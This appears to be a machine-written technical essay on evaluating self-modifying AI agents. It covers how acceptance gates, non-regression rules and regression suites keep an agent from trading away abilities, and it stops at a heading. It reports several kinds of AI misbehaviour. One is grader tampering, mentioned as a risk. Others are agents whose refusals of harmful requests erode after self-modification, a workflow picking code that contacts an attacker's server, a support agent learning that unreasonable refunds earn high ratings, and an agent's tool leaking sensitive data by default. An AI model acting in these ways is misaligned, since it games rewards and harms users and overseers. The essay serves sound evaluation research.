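# Keeping a self-modifying agent from trading one capability for another: uncorrelated metrics, non-regression rules and regression suites

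## How an agent changes itself and how a new version is judged

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The program gives the model a task, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, and repeats this until the model stops or the budget runs out. The *harness*, which some authors call the "scaffold", is everything in the agent except the model: the prompts, tools, memory and the code that controls the loop. A self-modifying agent uses its own experience to change parts of its harness, or the model, and then keeps working with those changes.

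In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only once it has proved that the rewrite will bring better results. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the theoretical upper limit of self-improvement. In practice nobody can supply such proofs for an agent built on a language model, since even an extra testing tool may help in one setting and confuse the agent in another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces proof with testing. Its agent edits its own Python code, and every new version has to attempt a set of programming problems. If a change makes the agent worse at something that no test covers, the tests won't stop the damage from passing into the next version.

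### What an agent can change

The smallest change an agent can make to itself is a sentence in its prompt. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrote its opening instructions so that it would create the required output file as early as possible and improve it afterwards. It also changed its control code by switching on a counter that, after 50 tool messages, warns the model that it seems to be stuck in a loop and tells it to pick the smallest remaining step.

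*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 108 methods, including ones that change the agent's other parts. SWE-Exp changes the agent's memory by condensing past bug repairs, including failed ones, into notes the agent can look up when a new bug report arrives. CODESKILL extracts skills, which are reusable written procedures, from records of earlier coding sessions. Live-SWE-agent makes new tools by writing small utility programs during a job and revising them as it works. Self-Play SWE-RL changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training, by having the same model plant bugs in code, try to repair them, and learn from the outcome.

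Only 14 of the 108 methods mainly change weights. Ren and colleagues point out that harness changes are faster and easier to reverse than weight changes. An engineer can remove a bad lesson from a memory file by deleting a line, but a bad lesson learned in training is spread across billions of weights.

### One round of self-modification

In this section, the *incumbent* is the version now in use and the *candidate* is a proposed replacement. In Self-Harness, a round begins with the incumbent attempting a set of tasks while the system records every message, command and result. One experiment drew 64 tasks from Terminal-Bench-2.0, a collection of command-line jobs with automatic checks. The system then groups the failed runs, putting two together only if they match on what the checker rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and what general habit lay behind that behaviour. Two timeouts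 with different causes therefore go into separate groups, because they need different repairs.

The same model, still running in the current harness, then proposes those repairs. It receives the groups of failures, a list of the parts it may edit, a record of working behaviour it should preserve, and a summary of edits already tried. It returns several candidates, each with one narrow change aimed at one kind of failure.

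Each candidate then attempts the tasks, usually twice each. They include tasks whose failures prompted the change and others whose transcripts the proposing model never sees. An *acceptance gate*, the procedure that decides whether a candidate replaces the incumbent, compares the results. The system merges passing candidates into the next incumbent, logs the rest, and starts again.

With the model MiniMax M2.5, this process produced three lasting edits: the early output file, the 50-message limit, and a reminder about how to label images. The pass rate rose from 42.2% to 53.9%. One task asked for the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in a dataset. The agent explored the data at length under the old harness and stopped without writing an answer file. With the new harness, it wrote the file and read it back to check it.

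*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, in which the best version so far reviews its predecessors' results and then makes the next edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks the version to modify from an archive, so it can also choose an older or weaker one. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, fit more than a dozen systems to the same four stages of diagnosis, proposal, validation and deployment. They also insist on keeping the grading scripts and logs where the agent cannot write to them, because an agent that can edit its grader can pass any test.

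These loops raise scores. SICA went from 17% to 53% on a sample of 50 bug reports, and the Darwin Gödel Machine went from 20% to 50% on a similar test. Both used models from 2024 and early 2025.

### The vocabulary of testing

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic, defines a *task* as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. One attempt at a task is a *trial*, and the logic that scores it is a *grader*. A *metric* is any number computed from trials in the same way for every version, such as the share of tasks passed, the cost per task or the time taken. A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks with graders, used to give different agents the same test. The most common benchmark in this field is SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. An agent passes one of its tasks only if the agent's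 patch makes the failing tests succeed without breaking others.

A *held-out* task is one whose contents and results never reach the process that proposes changes. Without such tasks, an agent could raise its score by writing the answers into its own memory file. The gate may still use held-out results to choose between candidates, as it does in Self-Harness. After many rounds, the chosen version may then suit those particular tasks. Zhou and colleagues therefore want three separate sets, one for making changes, one for selecting among them, and one for the final report.

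A *regression* occurs when a new version can no longer do something an earlier version could. This meaning is unrelated to regression in statistics.

*Correlation* measures how closely two metrics move together from one version to the next. It runs from 1 (they rise and fall in step) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (one rises as the other falls). Take five versions of an agent with these invented scores:

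| Version | Fixing bugs | Writing new code | Searching documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 51 | 72 |
| 2 | 44 | 52 | 67 |
| 3 | 48 | 57 | 71 |
| 4 | 46 | 55 | 69 |
| 5 | 52 | 60 | 71 |

The correlation of two columns is a fraction based on each score's difference from its column's average. The numerator multiplies the two differences for each version and adds up the products. The denominator is the square root of (sum of squared differences in one column × sum of squared differences in the other). For fixing bugs and writing new code this gives 64 / √(80 × 54) = 0.97. For fixing bugs and searching documents it gives 2 / √(80 × 16) = 0.06. A version's bug-fixing score therefore predicts its new-code score quite well and its document-search score almost not at all. In version 2, for example, both coding scores went up while search lost five points.

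Even among coding tests, some pairs of scores seem to move together far more than others. In the scores that Robeyns and colleagues published for sixteen versions of SICA, the correlation between SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, is 0.42. The correlation between LiveCodeBench and a test of file editing is 0.04. Sixteen versions are too few to estimate these correlations precisely.

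### Why the same agent gets two different scores

An unchanged agent will usually get a different score when the same test is run again. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points.

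Some of this variation between runs is deliberate. A language model normally picks each next token at random from the ones it rates as likely, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token and so repeat itself exactly, but one agent's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at that setting. Computers that serve large models split the arithmetic across many processors and handle requests in batches, which changes the rounding slightly, and the agent's tools can also respond differently from run to run. Even a tiny difference can change the rest of a run, because everything the agent does builds on what it has already written. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and end up with different strategies.

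Results are less stable on some tasks than on others. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one configuration on 32 test points. Fifteen passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. So a single failure on a task that used to pass is weak evidence that the agent has lost a capability.

### The single-score gate

The usual gate is one line long: keep the change if the score did not fall. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, write it as

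J(new) ≥ J(old)

where J is the agent's success rate on later tasks that played no part in forming the change. Many systems settle for less, such as a check that the new code compiles.

Noise already weakens this gate. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, and each takes the test once, the candidate will still score at least as high about half the time or more. But suppose the scores were exact. The gate would still have a gap, because J is a total. For tasks with a pass-or-fail result, let G be the share that only the candidate passes and R the share that only the incumbent passes. Zhou and colleagues call these the acquisition rate and the regression rate. Then

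J(new) − J(old) = G − R

and the gate accepts any candidate for which G is at least as large as R. It makes no difference whether the candidate gained two tasks and lost one, or gained forty and lost thirty-nine. Large exchanges of this kind do occur: a typical edit by the Darwin Gödel Machine repairs about 7 tasks out of 58 and breaks about 6, according to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), though some of those switches will be noise.

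An average over several benchmarks has the same gap. Here are SICA's published scores, in percent, for its starting version and its fourth revision:

| Ability | Start | Revision 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing files | 82 | 88 | +6 |
| Locating a definition in a codebase | 35 | 31 | −4 |
| Fixing real bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 17 | 38 | +21 |
| Competition-style problems (LiveCodeBench) | 65 | 54 | −11 |

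The plain average rises from 49.75 to 52.75, so a gate on the average would replace the starting version with revision 4, even though the score on competition-style problems fell by eleven points. That benchmark was a sample of 50 questions, on which a ten-point difference can easily arise by chance, so the real loss may have been smaller. An average can still hide a loss, and the more abilities it covers, the larger the loss it can hide. With ten equally weighted abilities, one can fall from 80 to 35 while the other nine gain five points each, and the average stays level, so the gate accepts the candidate. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) records a case from a Darwin Gödel Machine run on a board game, in which the composite score rose from 347.0 to 357.8 while wins against one opponent fell from 19 to 9.

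Weighted scores can also let an agent trade accuracy for speed or lower cost. When SICA chooses which version should make the next edit, it uses a formula that puts half the weight on benchmark results, a quarter on speed and a quarter on cost, with cost measured against a ceiling of $10 per problem. A saving of $2 per problem therefore counts as much as a gain of ten percentage points in accuracy. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a deployed system for answering questions about sports data that combines readability, relevance, factual correctness and several other qualities into one score. That score rose from 78.2 to 89.0 over thirty versions, but it doesn't show on its own whether factual correctness improved.

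Checking only the failure that prompted a change can miss harm to other behaviour. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), a stricter gate replayed past cases and rejected 383 changes. Of these, 211 had improved results on the failure they targeted but made protected behaviour worse.

The remedy examined here is for developers to track several metrics separately instead of adding the scores together. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of tracking task performance, generalisation to new tasks, retention of old abilities, reliability, efficiency and calibration (how well the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success). A candidate would replace the incumbent only if none of the metrics fell. This rule adds little protection if the metrics all move together. In the invented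 scores above, a gate that used just the two coding metrics would have accepted version 2, which fell only on the document-search metric.

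## How self-modification costs an agent abilities it already had

An agent that changes itself to handle new work can get worse at its old work. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call this *capability erosion* in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*. One form of it, long known in neural network training, is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network that learns one task and then another tends to get worse at the first. Most self-modifying agents never change their weights, but they can still lose abilities when an edit damages a prompt, skill library or control program that those abilities depend on.

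### How an update does damage

The mathematics is simplest for weights. Training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model does on some set of tasks. Let L_old be the loss on tasks the agent already handles, L_new the loss on the new tasks, and R the agent's current weights. An update moves R a short way in the direction that lowers L_new fastest. That direction is −g, where g lists the slope of L_new for each weight, and the step size is η. Yu and colleagues show that for small steps the old loss then changes by

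L_old(R − ηg) − L_old(R) ≈ (η²/2) · gᵀHg

where H is the curvature of the old loss, a table of how sharply L_old rises as the weights move away from their current values. The product gᵀHg is large when the update moves weights that the old tasks depend on, and zero when it moves only weights that make no difference to them.

The size of a weight update is a poor guide to the harm it does. For example, a model might have two weights, where the old loss has curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second. With a slope of 1 and a step size of 0.1, an update to the first weight adds 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 to the old loss, while an equally large update to the second adds 0.005.

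The formula assumes that no small change to the weights would make the incumbent better at the old tasks. If the agent still has something to learn there, the formula gains another term, −η(g_old · g), where g_old is the slope of the old loss. This term is negative when both sets of tasks move the weights in the same direction, and the agent then improves at both, so an update can erode old abilities but doesn't always do so.

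The formula also applies only to settings that can change by tiny amounts. Yu and colleagues extend the idea to prompts, skills and workflows, but the formula is only an analogy there, because a single wrong character in a control program can stop the whole agent.

Their remedy is to add a penalty, of strength λ, for moving in directions that matter to the old tasks. Once λ is large, doubling it cuts the upper limit on the damage to about a quarter, but it also roughly halves the step the agent takes towards the new tasks, so the agent learns them more slowly.

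An agent can lose an ability when its skill library runs out of room. In one of Yu and colleagues' experiments, an agent solved problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, with a library that held at most 30 skills. When the library overflowed, the system deleted the skills that the agent used least often. The agent studied algebra, then geometry, then number theory. During number theory it had little reason to look up its geometry skills, such as finding a polygon's area by cutting it into triangles. Most look-ups went to new skills, and the system eventually deleted useful geometry skills. The deletion rule relied on recent use, which is a poor predictor of how much the agent will need a skill when geometry problems return.

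A series of sensible repairs can make an agent's *workflow*, the sequence of steps and prompts it follows, worse. Yu and colleagues used EvoAgentX, a system that rewrites its workflow after failures, on the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench. In a long task, one malformed intermediate result can ruin every later step, so the system added a step to check such results. More failures led to more checks. Eventually the workflow rejected valid actions because their form was slightly unusual, then fell back on a cautious default or ended a conversation it could have rescued. Simple requests, which the original workflow had handled without these checks, now had to pass them too.

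There is also a general reason to expect losses in whatever the developers don't measure. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a machine whose objective mentions only J of them. The machine solves

maximise Ũ(s₁, …, s_J) subject to C(s₁, …, s_L) ≤ 0

where s₁ to s_L are the levels of the attributes, Ũ is the objective, and C is a resource limit on which every attribute draws. They prove that if the machine settles on a best solution, every attribute missing from the objective ends at the lowest level it can take. As long as such an attribute is above its minimum, the machine can lower it and spend the freed resource on something that counts.

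The 30-slot skill store is a shared resource of this kind. Suppose it holds ten skills each for algebra, geometry and number theory, but the score covers only algebra and number theory. Replacing a geometry skill with a useful algebra skill then always raises the score. The first few replacements may do little harm, but if they continue, the store ends up with no geometry skills and the agent loses that ability.

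This theorem describes the end point of unlimited optimisation, while a real agent may stop after five or twenty updates. It also applies only where abilities compete, which they don't always do. A better file-editing tool, for example, probably helps an agent both fix bugs and write new code. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose a solution. If the machine has to leave the unmentioned attributes unchanged, its gains on the objective can be real gains for the person. To apply this, an agent's developers need to know what those attributes are and measure them.

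### What Yu and colleagues measured

To show that an update caused a loss, a study needs scores from before and after the update, and some idea of how much the score would have changed anyway. The best-known figures from Yu and colleagues, which appear in their abstract, don't include a score from before the update.

Those figures come from the workflow experiment, which used two copies of a workflow built for simple tasks. Both were rewritten on complex tasks. One copy changed freely, while the other received reminders of what had made the original succeed, such as its main objectives and output rules. Both then retried the simple tasks. The table gives the percentage scores after the changes for this experiment and three others.

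| What the agent changed | Earlier ability tested | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow (GPT-5.1) | Simple customer-service tasks | 41.8 | 52.8 |
| Skills (GPT-4o mini) | Algebra | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Weights (Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights) | Anatomy questions | 68.9 | 70.3 |
| Memory (average of two models) | Three areas of mathematics | 81.6 | 83.3 |

The scores of 41.8% without protection and 52.8% with it were both measured after the rewriting, so the gap between them shows the effect of the protection. The results table has no score for the starting workflow, so it doesn't show how far the unprotected workflow fell, or whether it fell at all. The gap is also small when counted in tasks. The percentages correspond to 27 and 35 solved out of 68 simple tasks in three domains, in a single round of testing. The unprotected copy also did worse on the complex tasks,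 with 23.9% against 33.4%, so compared with the protected copy, it hadn't traded simple tasks for complex ones.

Yu and colleagues report scores from before and after an agent changed its memory, a file of strategy notes on counting and probability, prealgebra and number theory. After the agent updated the file while working on geometry, its average score on the three older subjects fell from 83.9% to 81.6%, a loss of about 28 correct answers out of 1,200. With protection for notes that had repeatedly proved useful, the score fell only to 83.3%. The model itself stayed the same, so the edits to the file are the most likely cause. But Yu and colleagues report no second test of the unchanged file, so ordinary variation between runs could account for some of a drop this small.

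The skill results are harder to interpret. The unprotected agent's algebra score kept falling as it moved on to other subjects, which fits the explanation that it had deleted skills. But protection helped most with number theory, by 2.4 to 2.6 points depending on the model, compared with 1.6 to 1.8 points for algebra. Number theory came last, so its skills could not have been lost while the agent learned a later subject. The protected system also merged similar skills before adding new ones, which may have improved its library in ways unrelated to forgetting.

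In the experiment on weights, two small models trained themselves on medical questions, and protection raised the final scores by 0.1 to 1.4 points. The smaller model scored only about 30% on anatomy. Guessing would give 25% on these four-option questions, so the model had little ability to lose.

### An agent that declines without changing

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing control, an agent that works through the same tasks as the other agents but never updates anything. The tasks in its benchmark, EvoPathBench, simulate trading. In each episode an agent sees a market for 24 steps, can place orders at three of them, and gets a score based on its return, with deductions for breaking risk limits. The six kinds of market include one with a steady trend and one with sudden jumps.

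The benchmark has 1,800 task streams with five learning episodes each, and 600 of these streams test retention. In a retention stream, the agent learns from two episodes of one kind of market and then from three episodes of other kinds. Lin and colleagues test it on the same unseen episode of the first kind twice, after the second update and after the fifth. If the score is lower the second time, the difference counts as a loss. If it is higher, the loss is zero. These are the results for the agent that never updates and for four methods that rewrite written skills:

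| Method | Share of paths with a decline | Mean loss | Mean loss in the worst 10% of paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updates | 23.6% | 0.93 | 7.46 |
| SkillX | 10.6% | 0.26 | 2.36 |
| SkillBoost | 21.3% | 0.72 | 5.80 |
| SkillGrad | 24.1% | 0.71 | 5.35 |
| SkillOpt | 20.8% | 1.45 | 12.67 |

The agent that never updates declined on 23.6% of its paths, more often than eight of the nine other methods in the study. It can't have forgotten anything, so its declines are ordinary variation between runs. Its average change was close to zero (−0.08) because rises nearly cancelled falls. The loss measure counts only falls, so noise alone produces a loss. If a score goes up one point half the time and down one point the other half, the average change is zero and the average loss is half a point.

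A count of declines therefore means little without subtracting the count for an agent that didn't change. After Lin and colleagues subtract the baseline's mean loss, only SkillOpt does worse than not learning at all. It declined slightly less often than the baseline, but its declines averaged 5.6 points, against the baseline's 3.1. The two agents faced the same streams and differed only in whether they updated, so the extra loss can be attributed to updating.

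Lin and colleagues, who also tested safeguards for accepting updates, conclude that losses are concentrated in a minority of paths. The worst tenth of SkillOpt's paths account for about 87% of its total loss. But concentration alone isn't evidence of forgetting, because the worst tenth of the baseline's paths account for about 81% of its total loss, and the baseline forgot nothing. Stronger evidence is that SkillOpt's worst paths were much worse than the baseline's.

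The low losses of some other methods are less impressive than they look. SkillX lost little, but it did no better than the baseline on markets with a changed format or different opponents, which suggests it had learned little that it could lose. Written rules may also make an agent trade more consistently from run to run, which would reduce its declines whether or not the rules were good.

Lin and colleagues show that a single test run can mislead. They ran one saved SkillBoost agent 50 times on each of two episodes. On the first, the agent's skills raised its average score by 0.8 points, yet it did worse than the baseline in 7 of the 50 runs. On the second, it did worse in 48 of 50. Only the second result is reliable evidence of harm, but any one of the 7 bad runs on the first episode, seen alone, would have looked much the same.

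The order of the updates matters too. SkillOpt finished 5.6 points above the baseline after five learning episodes in their original order, but 3.9 points below it after the same five in reverse order. An agent's losses in one sequence of updates may therefore be a poor predictor of its losses in another.

### One faulty edit

An agent can break more suddenly than averages over hundreds of paths show. In *SEAGym*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) followed one agent through 20 updates to its harness. The updating method, AHE, can rewrite prompts, tools and *middleware*, which is code that sits between the model and the rest of the program and can, for example, add a reminder to the conversation. The agent learned from 80 tasks, a mix of command-line jobs and expert-level exam questions. Zheng and colleagues then ran saved versions of the agent on all 80 again.

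| Updates so far | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, of 80 | 34 | 38 | 37 | 42 | 6 | 43 |
| Runs that ended in an error | 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 66 | 5 |

The collapse to six came from the middleware, which built its reminders in a message format that other parts of the program didn't accept. Most runs crashed as a result, including runs on tasks the agent had solved from the start. Update 19 corrected part of the format and update 20 corrected the rest, and the agent regained most of the lost tasks at the same time. SEAGym had no parallel agent without updates to compare against, but the cause is still clear because Zheng and colleagues found the fault in the code and repairing it reversed the loss.

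Even a gate on the total score would have stopped a fall from 42 to 6, but it would have accepted the final version. That version solved 13 tasks the original had failed, but failed 4 the original had solved.

Some of those four may be noise. One task, building a networked key-value store, alternated between pass and fail over the first four saved versions, as an unstable task would. Another, splitting a large text dataset into smaller files, passed in the first four versions and crashed in the last two, which looks more like a real loss. Zheng and colleagues suggest that new rules made the agent take longer and more fragile routes on some tasks. One such rule made it do web research and run verification code before answering an exam question, similar to the checks that accumulated in Yu and colleagues' workflow.

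This agent recovered because it had updates left to repair itself. Another run, which learned only from exam questions, developed a similar message fault late in the run. An intermediate version had solved 47.3% of the held-out tasks from the main experiment, but the final version solved none. Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of tasks the agent studied before each update, which was 20 in the main run. Between the first version and the last, its score on held-out tasks fell from 38.2% to 23.6% with 10 tasks per update, and from 41.8% to 25.5% with 80. Many of the failures in both runs again came from faults in the program that runs the agent.

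### Losses of safety behaviour

A self-modifying agent can become less likely to refuse harmful requests without anyone noticing, because programming tests don't measure refusal. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured refusal in several agents before and after the agents modified themselves. One of them, SE-Agent, is a coding agent that writes notes on strategies that worked. After three rounds on the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, it received requests for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of these requests without its notes and 54.4% with the notes in its prompt, while the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the notes as reference material and decide for itself raised refusals to only 66.9%.

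Changes to a workflow had a similar effect. AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows, spent 20 rounds improving one for short programming problems, and the workflow's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow looked harmless. It wrote three answers but could give the user only one, and it could choose a more detailed answer over a safer one, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would predict. In one case, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulated message.

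Safety can decline gradually or suddenly. Shao and colleagues tracked models training on self-generated problems and found that the share of safe responses drifted down over 200 training steps. A simulated customer-service agent with a growing memory behaved steadily for dozens of rounds. Then, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings.

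SE-Agent used the same model in both tests, and a fall of 45 percentage points in its refusal rate is too large to put down to chance. It is less clear what about the notes caused the fall. They made the prompt longer and filled it with talk of coding, and equally long notes with nothing learned in them might have lowered refusals too. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object more broadly in *SEABENCH* that the before-and-after comparisons don't trace failures to particular acts of self-modification.

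In their own benchmark, Das and colleagues pair every self-modifying agent with a copy that doesn't update. Both act as a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. The self-modifying agent first works through ordinary tasks that reward it for being quicker or more thorough, and it may edit its instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then switch off updating and give both agents new tasks, each of which an agent can complete safely. By then, one agent had written a tool that hid sensitive details only if the caller asked, when it should have hidden them by default.

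The self-modifying agents failed on safety in 316 of 720 tests and their twins in none, but Das and colleagues selected the tests for this difference. They started with tests that an agent without updates had passed, then rewrote them to find versions that the self-modifying agent failed and the twin still passed. The result proves that such failures exist, but not how common they are. Across all the versions they tried, the self-modifying agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the twins failed 833 (24%). That eight-point gap is a better estimate, though probably still too high, because they were searching for tests that would produce a gap.

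The same updates raised the completion rate on the 720 tests from 35.7% to 47.2%, but ordinary ability fell in one case. When the model Kimi K2.5 rewrote its tools and skills, its completion rate on later tasks fell by 12.5 percentage points, because the new tools suited the tasks that had prompted them and worked less well on others.

Comparisons with the twins can show that self-modification as a whole caused a loss of ability, but not which edit caused it. Das and colleagues point out that attributing a loss to one edit would require a twin that differs from the self-modifying agent only in that edit. An acceptance gate can make this comparison routinely if each candidate differs from the incumbent by a single change and both take the same tests.

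## Choosing the rule for accepting a new version

An acceptance gate needs a rule that turns a list of scores into a yes or a no. Take an incumbent that scores 60 on coding, 80 on retrieval (finding the right document), 95 on refusing harmful requests and 100 on format, the share of answers that follow the required layout. Three candidates would change those scores as follows:

| Candidate | Coding | Retrieval | Refusals | Format |
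|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | +5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, and for now they don't vary between runs. Whether each candidate should replace the incumbent depends on the rule.

### Four rules

Let dᵢ be a candidate's change on metric i, with higher scores always better. A *weighted average* gives each of the K metrics a weight wᵢ and accepts the candidate if

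w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K > 0

With equal weights, A and B both gain 0.5 points and C gains 1.125, so all three pass. This rule can settle any comparison, and it works well when the metrics already share a unit, such as two costs in dollars. It also has the longest history. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) notes that a Gödel machine has to prove that a change gives higher expected utility, which is a single number.

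The weights are hard to choose. Candidate A passes only if a point of retrieval counts for less than 1.5 points of coding, and C passes if it counts for less than 10. Someone has to set that ratio, and equal weights are also a choice. With equal weights, a candidate would pass if it gained six points on coding while its refusal score fell from 95 to 90, even though it would fail to refuse twice as many harmful requests. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) describe how the music service Spotify judges product changes. They warn that a good combined metric usually takes long research and strong agreement within the organisation, and that a large company may be too diverse for a single one.

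The *strict rule* accepts a candidate only if every tracked metric improves, so dᵢ > 0 for all i. It is appealing because nobody can object to a version that is better at everything. But once any metric reaches its maximum, the rule blocks all further changes. Format is already at 100, so the rule rejects A, B and C and would reject every later candidate too.

The strict rule causes trouble well before that point. It rejects good narrow changes like B, because a repair to the coding tools normally won't raise the refusal score. When scores are noisy, acceptance depends partly on chance. If three unaffected scores each rise by chance half the time, independently of one another, a coding repair will satisfy the rule on all three only one time in eight, however good it is.

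The *non-regression rule* asks for less. No metric may fall, and at least one must improve:

dᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and dⱼ > 0 for some j

Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. A metric at its maximum no longer causes a problem, because it only has to stay there. The rule accepts B but rejects A and C, even though C would raise coding by five points and lower retrieval by only half a point.

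To let candidates like C through, developers can name one metric as the target and treat the others as *protected metrics*, which need not improve but may not fall by more than a stated *margin*:

d_target ≥ δ, and dᵢ ≥ −εᵢ for every protected metric i

Here δ is the smallest gain worth having and εᵢ is the margin for metric i. Developers fix both before testing so they can't widen a margin to admit a candidate they like. With δ = 1, a one-point margin for retrieval, and zero margins for refusals and format, this rule accepts B and C and rejects A.

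| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, equal weights | accept | accept | accept |
| Strict rule | reject | reject | reject |
| Non-regression rule | reject | accept | reject |
| Target plus protected metrics | reject | accept | accept |

A margin permits a limited trade. To set it, the developers have to agree on how much retrieval performance they could lose without noticing or caring, but not on how many points of coding a point of retrieval is worth.

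A majority vote among the metrics can lead an agent back to versions it has already replaced. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with three versions that score (90, 60, 30), (30, 90, 60) and (60, 30, 90) on three abilities. The second version beats the first on two of the three abilities, as the third does the second and the first does the third. An agent that followed the majority could switch between them forever without getting any better. An AI judge that compares versions in pairs can fall into the same loop, because its preferences need not be consistent.

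### The argument for never letting a score fall

Let sᵢ(t) be the score on metric i after t accepted changes. The non-regression rule guarantees that sᵢ(t+1) ≥ sᵢ(t) at every step, and these inequalities form a chain:

sᵢ(T) ≥ sᵢ(T−1) ≥ … ≥ sᵢ(1) ≥ sᵢ(0)

Every later version is therefore at least as good as the first on every metric. This matters for an agent in daily use because its users have to work with each version, not just the last.

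If no dᵢ is negative and at least one is positive, the weighted average rises for any positive weights, so there is no need to decide how much one ability is worth relative to another. But if a candidate lowers even one metric, someone who puts nearly all the weight on that metric would conclude that the candidate is worse. The non-regression rule therefore accepts exactly those changes that everyone would accept, however they weight the abilities. A programmer might welcome candidate A and a librarian might not, but neither has a reason to object to B.

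The guarantee depends on three assumptions, any of which can fail. One is that the gate compares true scores. A gate that compares estimates will sometimes accept a real loss, and keeping that risk small requires statistical tests.

It also depends on the tests staying the same. Suppose the developers replace the retrieval test with a harder one, on which the incumbent scores 65 and the next version scores 66. The next version passes, but it may have become worse at the kind of question that only the old test contained, and the chain of inequalities no longer covers those questions.

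Finally, the gate relies on the metrics covering everything that matters. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* states that no finite set of metrics can guarantee that an unmeasured ability survives. Each metric is also a total, so gains on some tasks can hide losses on others, as they can with the single-score gate. Hamm and Zhang describe an agent with several safeguards against the same failure. Removing one of them changes no score, so the gate has no basis for rejecting the edit.

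### The non-regression rule in Self-Harness

Self-Harness, the earlier example of repeated testing and repair, applies the non-regression rule separately to passes on the held-in tasks, whose failures prompted the changes, and passes on the held-out tasks. Neither count may fall, and at least one must rise. Self-Harness therefore rejects a candidate that gains five passes on the held-in tasks but loses one on the held-out tasks, even though the total rises by four.

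Zhang and colleagues ran the system with three models on three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench-2.0, SWE-bench Verified, and AppWorld, in which an agent carries out jobs across several simulated apps. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed with the initial and final harnesses.

| Benchmark | Model | Held-in tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-2.0 | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0 → 50.0 | 40.5 → 61.9 |
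| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1 → 36.0 | 23.8 → 38.1 |
| | GLM-5 | 47.7 → 57.0 | 42.9 → 57.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.5 → 58.2 | 34.8 → 40.9 |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.1 → 42.5 | 18.2 → 39.4 |
| | GLM-5 | 53.7 → 58.2 | 48.5 → 50.0 |
| AppWorld | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.7 → 62.8 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.0 → 60.0 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| | GLM-5 | 47.8 → 92.2 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

All eighteen scores rose. This is partly expected, because the gate had used these same tasks to choose the edits and had rejected every edit that lowered either score. The smallest rise, from 48.5% to 50.0%, is one more success in 66 attempts. The table has no runs without a gate, so it can't show how much the gate contributed. Enough edits passed the non-regression rule to lift GLM-5's overall result on AppWorld from 44.4% to 85.0%, which addresses the worry that the rule would reject almost every change.

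The two scores in each run come from the same benchmark, so they mostly guard against edits that help only on the tasks the agent has studied. They do little to protect other abilities. A harness that improved on AppWorld could have become worse at fixing bugs or refusing harmful requests and still passed the gate. The developers would have to add a metric for each ability they wanted to protect.

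Another gap in Self-Harness is that the published algorithm adopts the merged version of a round's passing candidates without putting it through the gate. Two edits that are harmless alone can be harmful together. For example, one might limit the number of tool calls while the other adds a checking routine that needs many of them. Testing the merged version against the incumbent before adopting it would close this gap and would require one more evaluation. Zhang and colleagues say that changes with higher stakes need a stronger gate than pass rates alone.

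### Targets, protected metrics and mandatory checks

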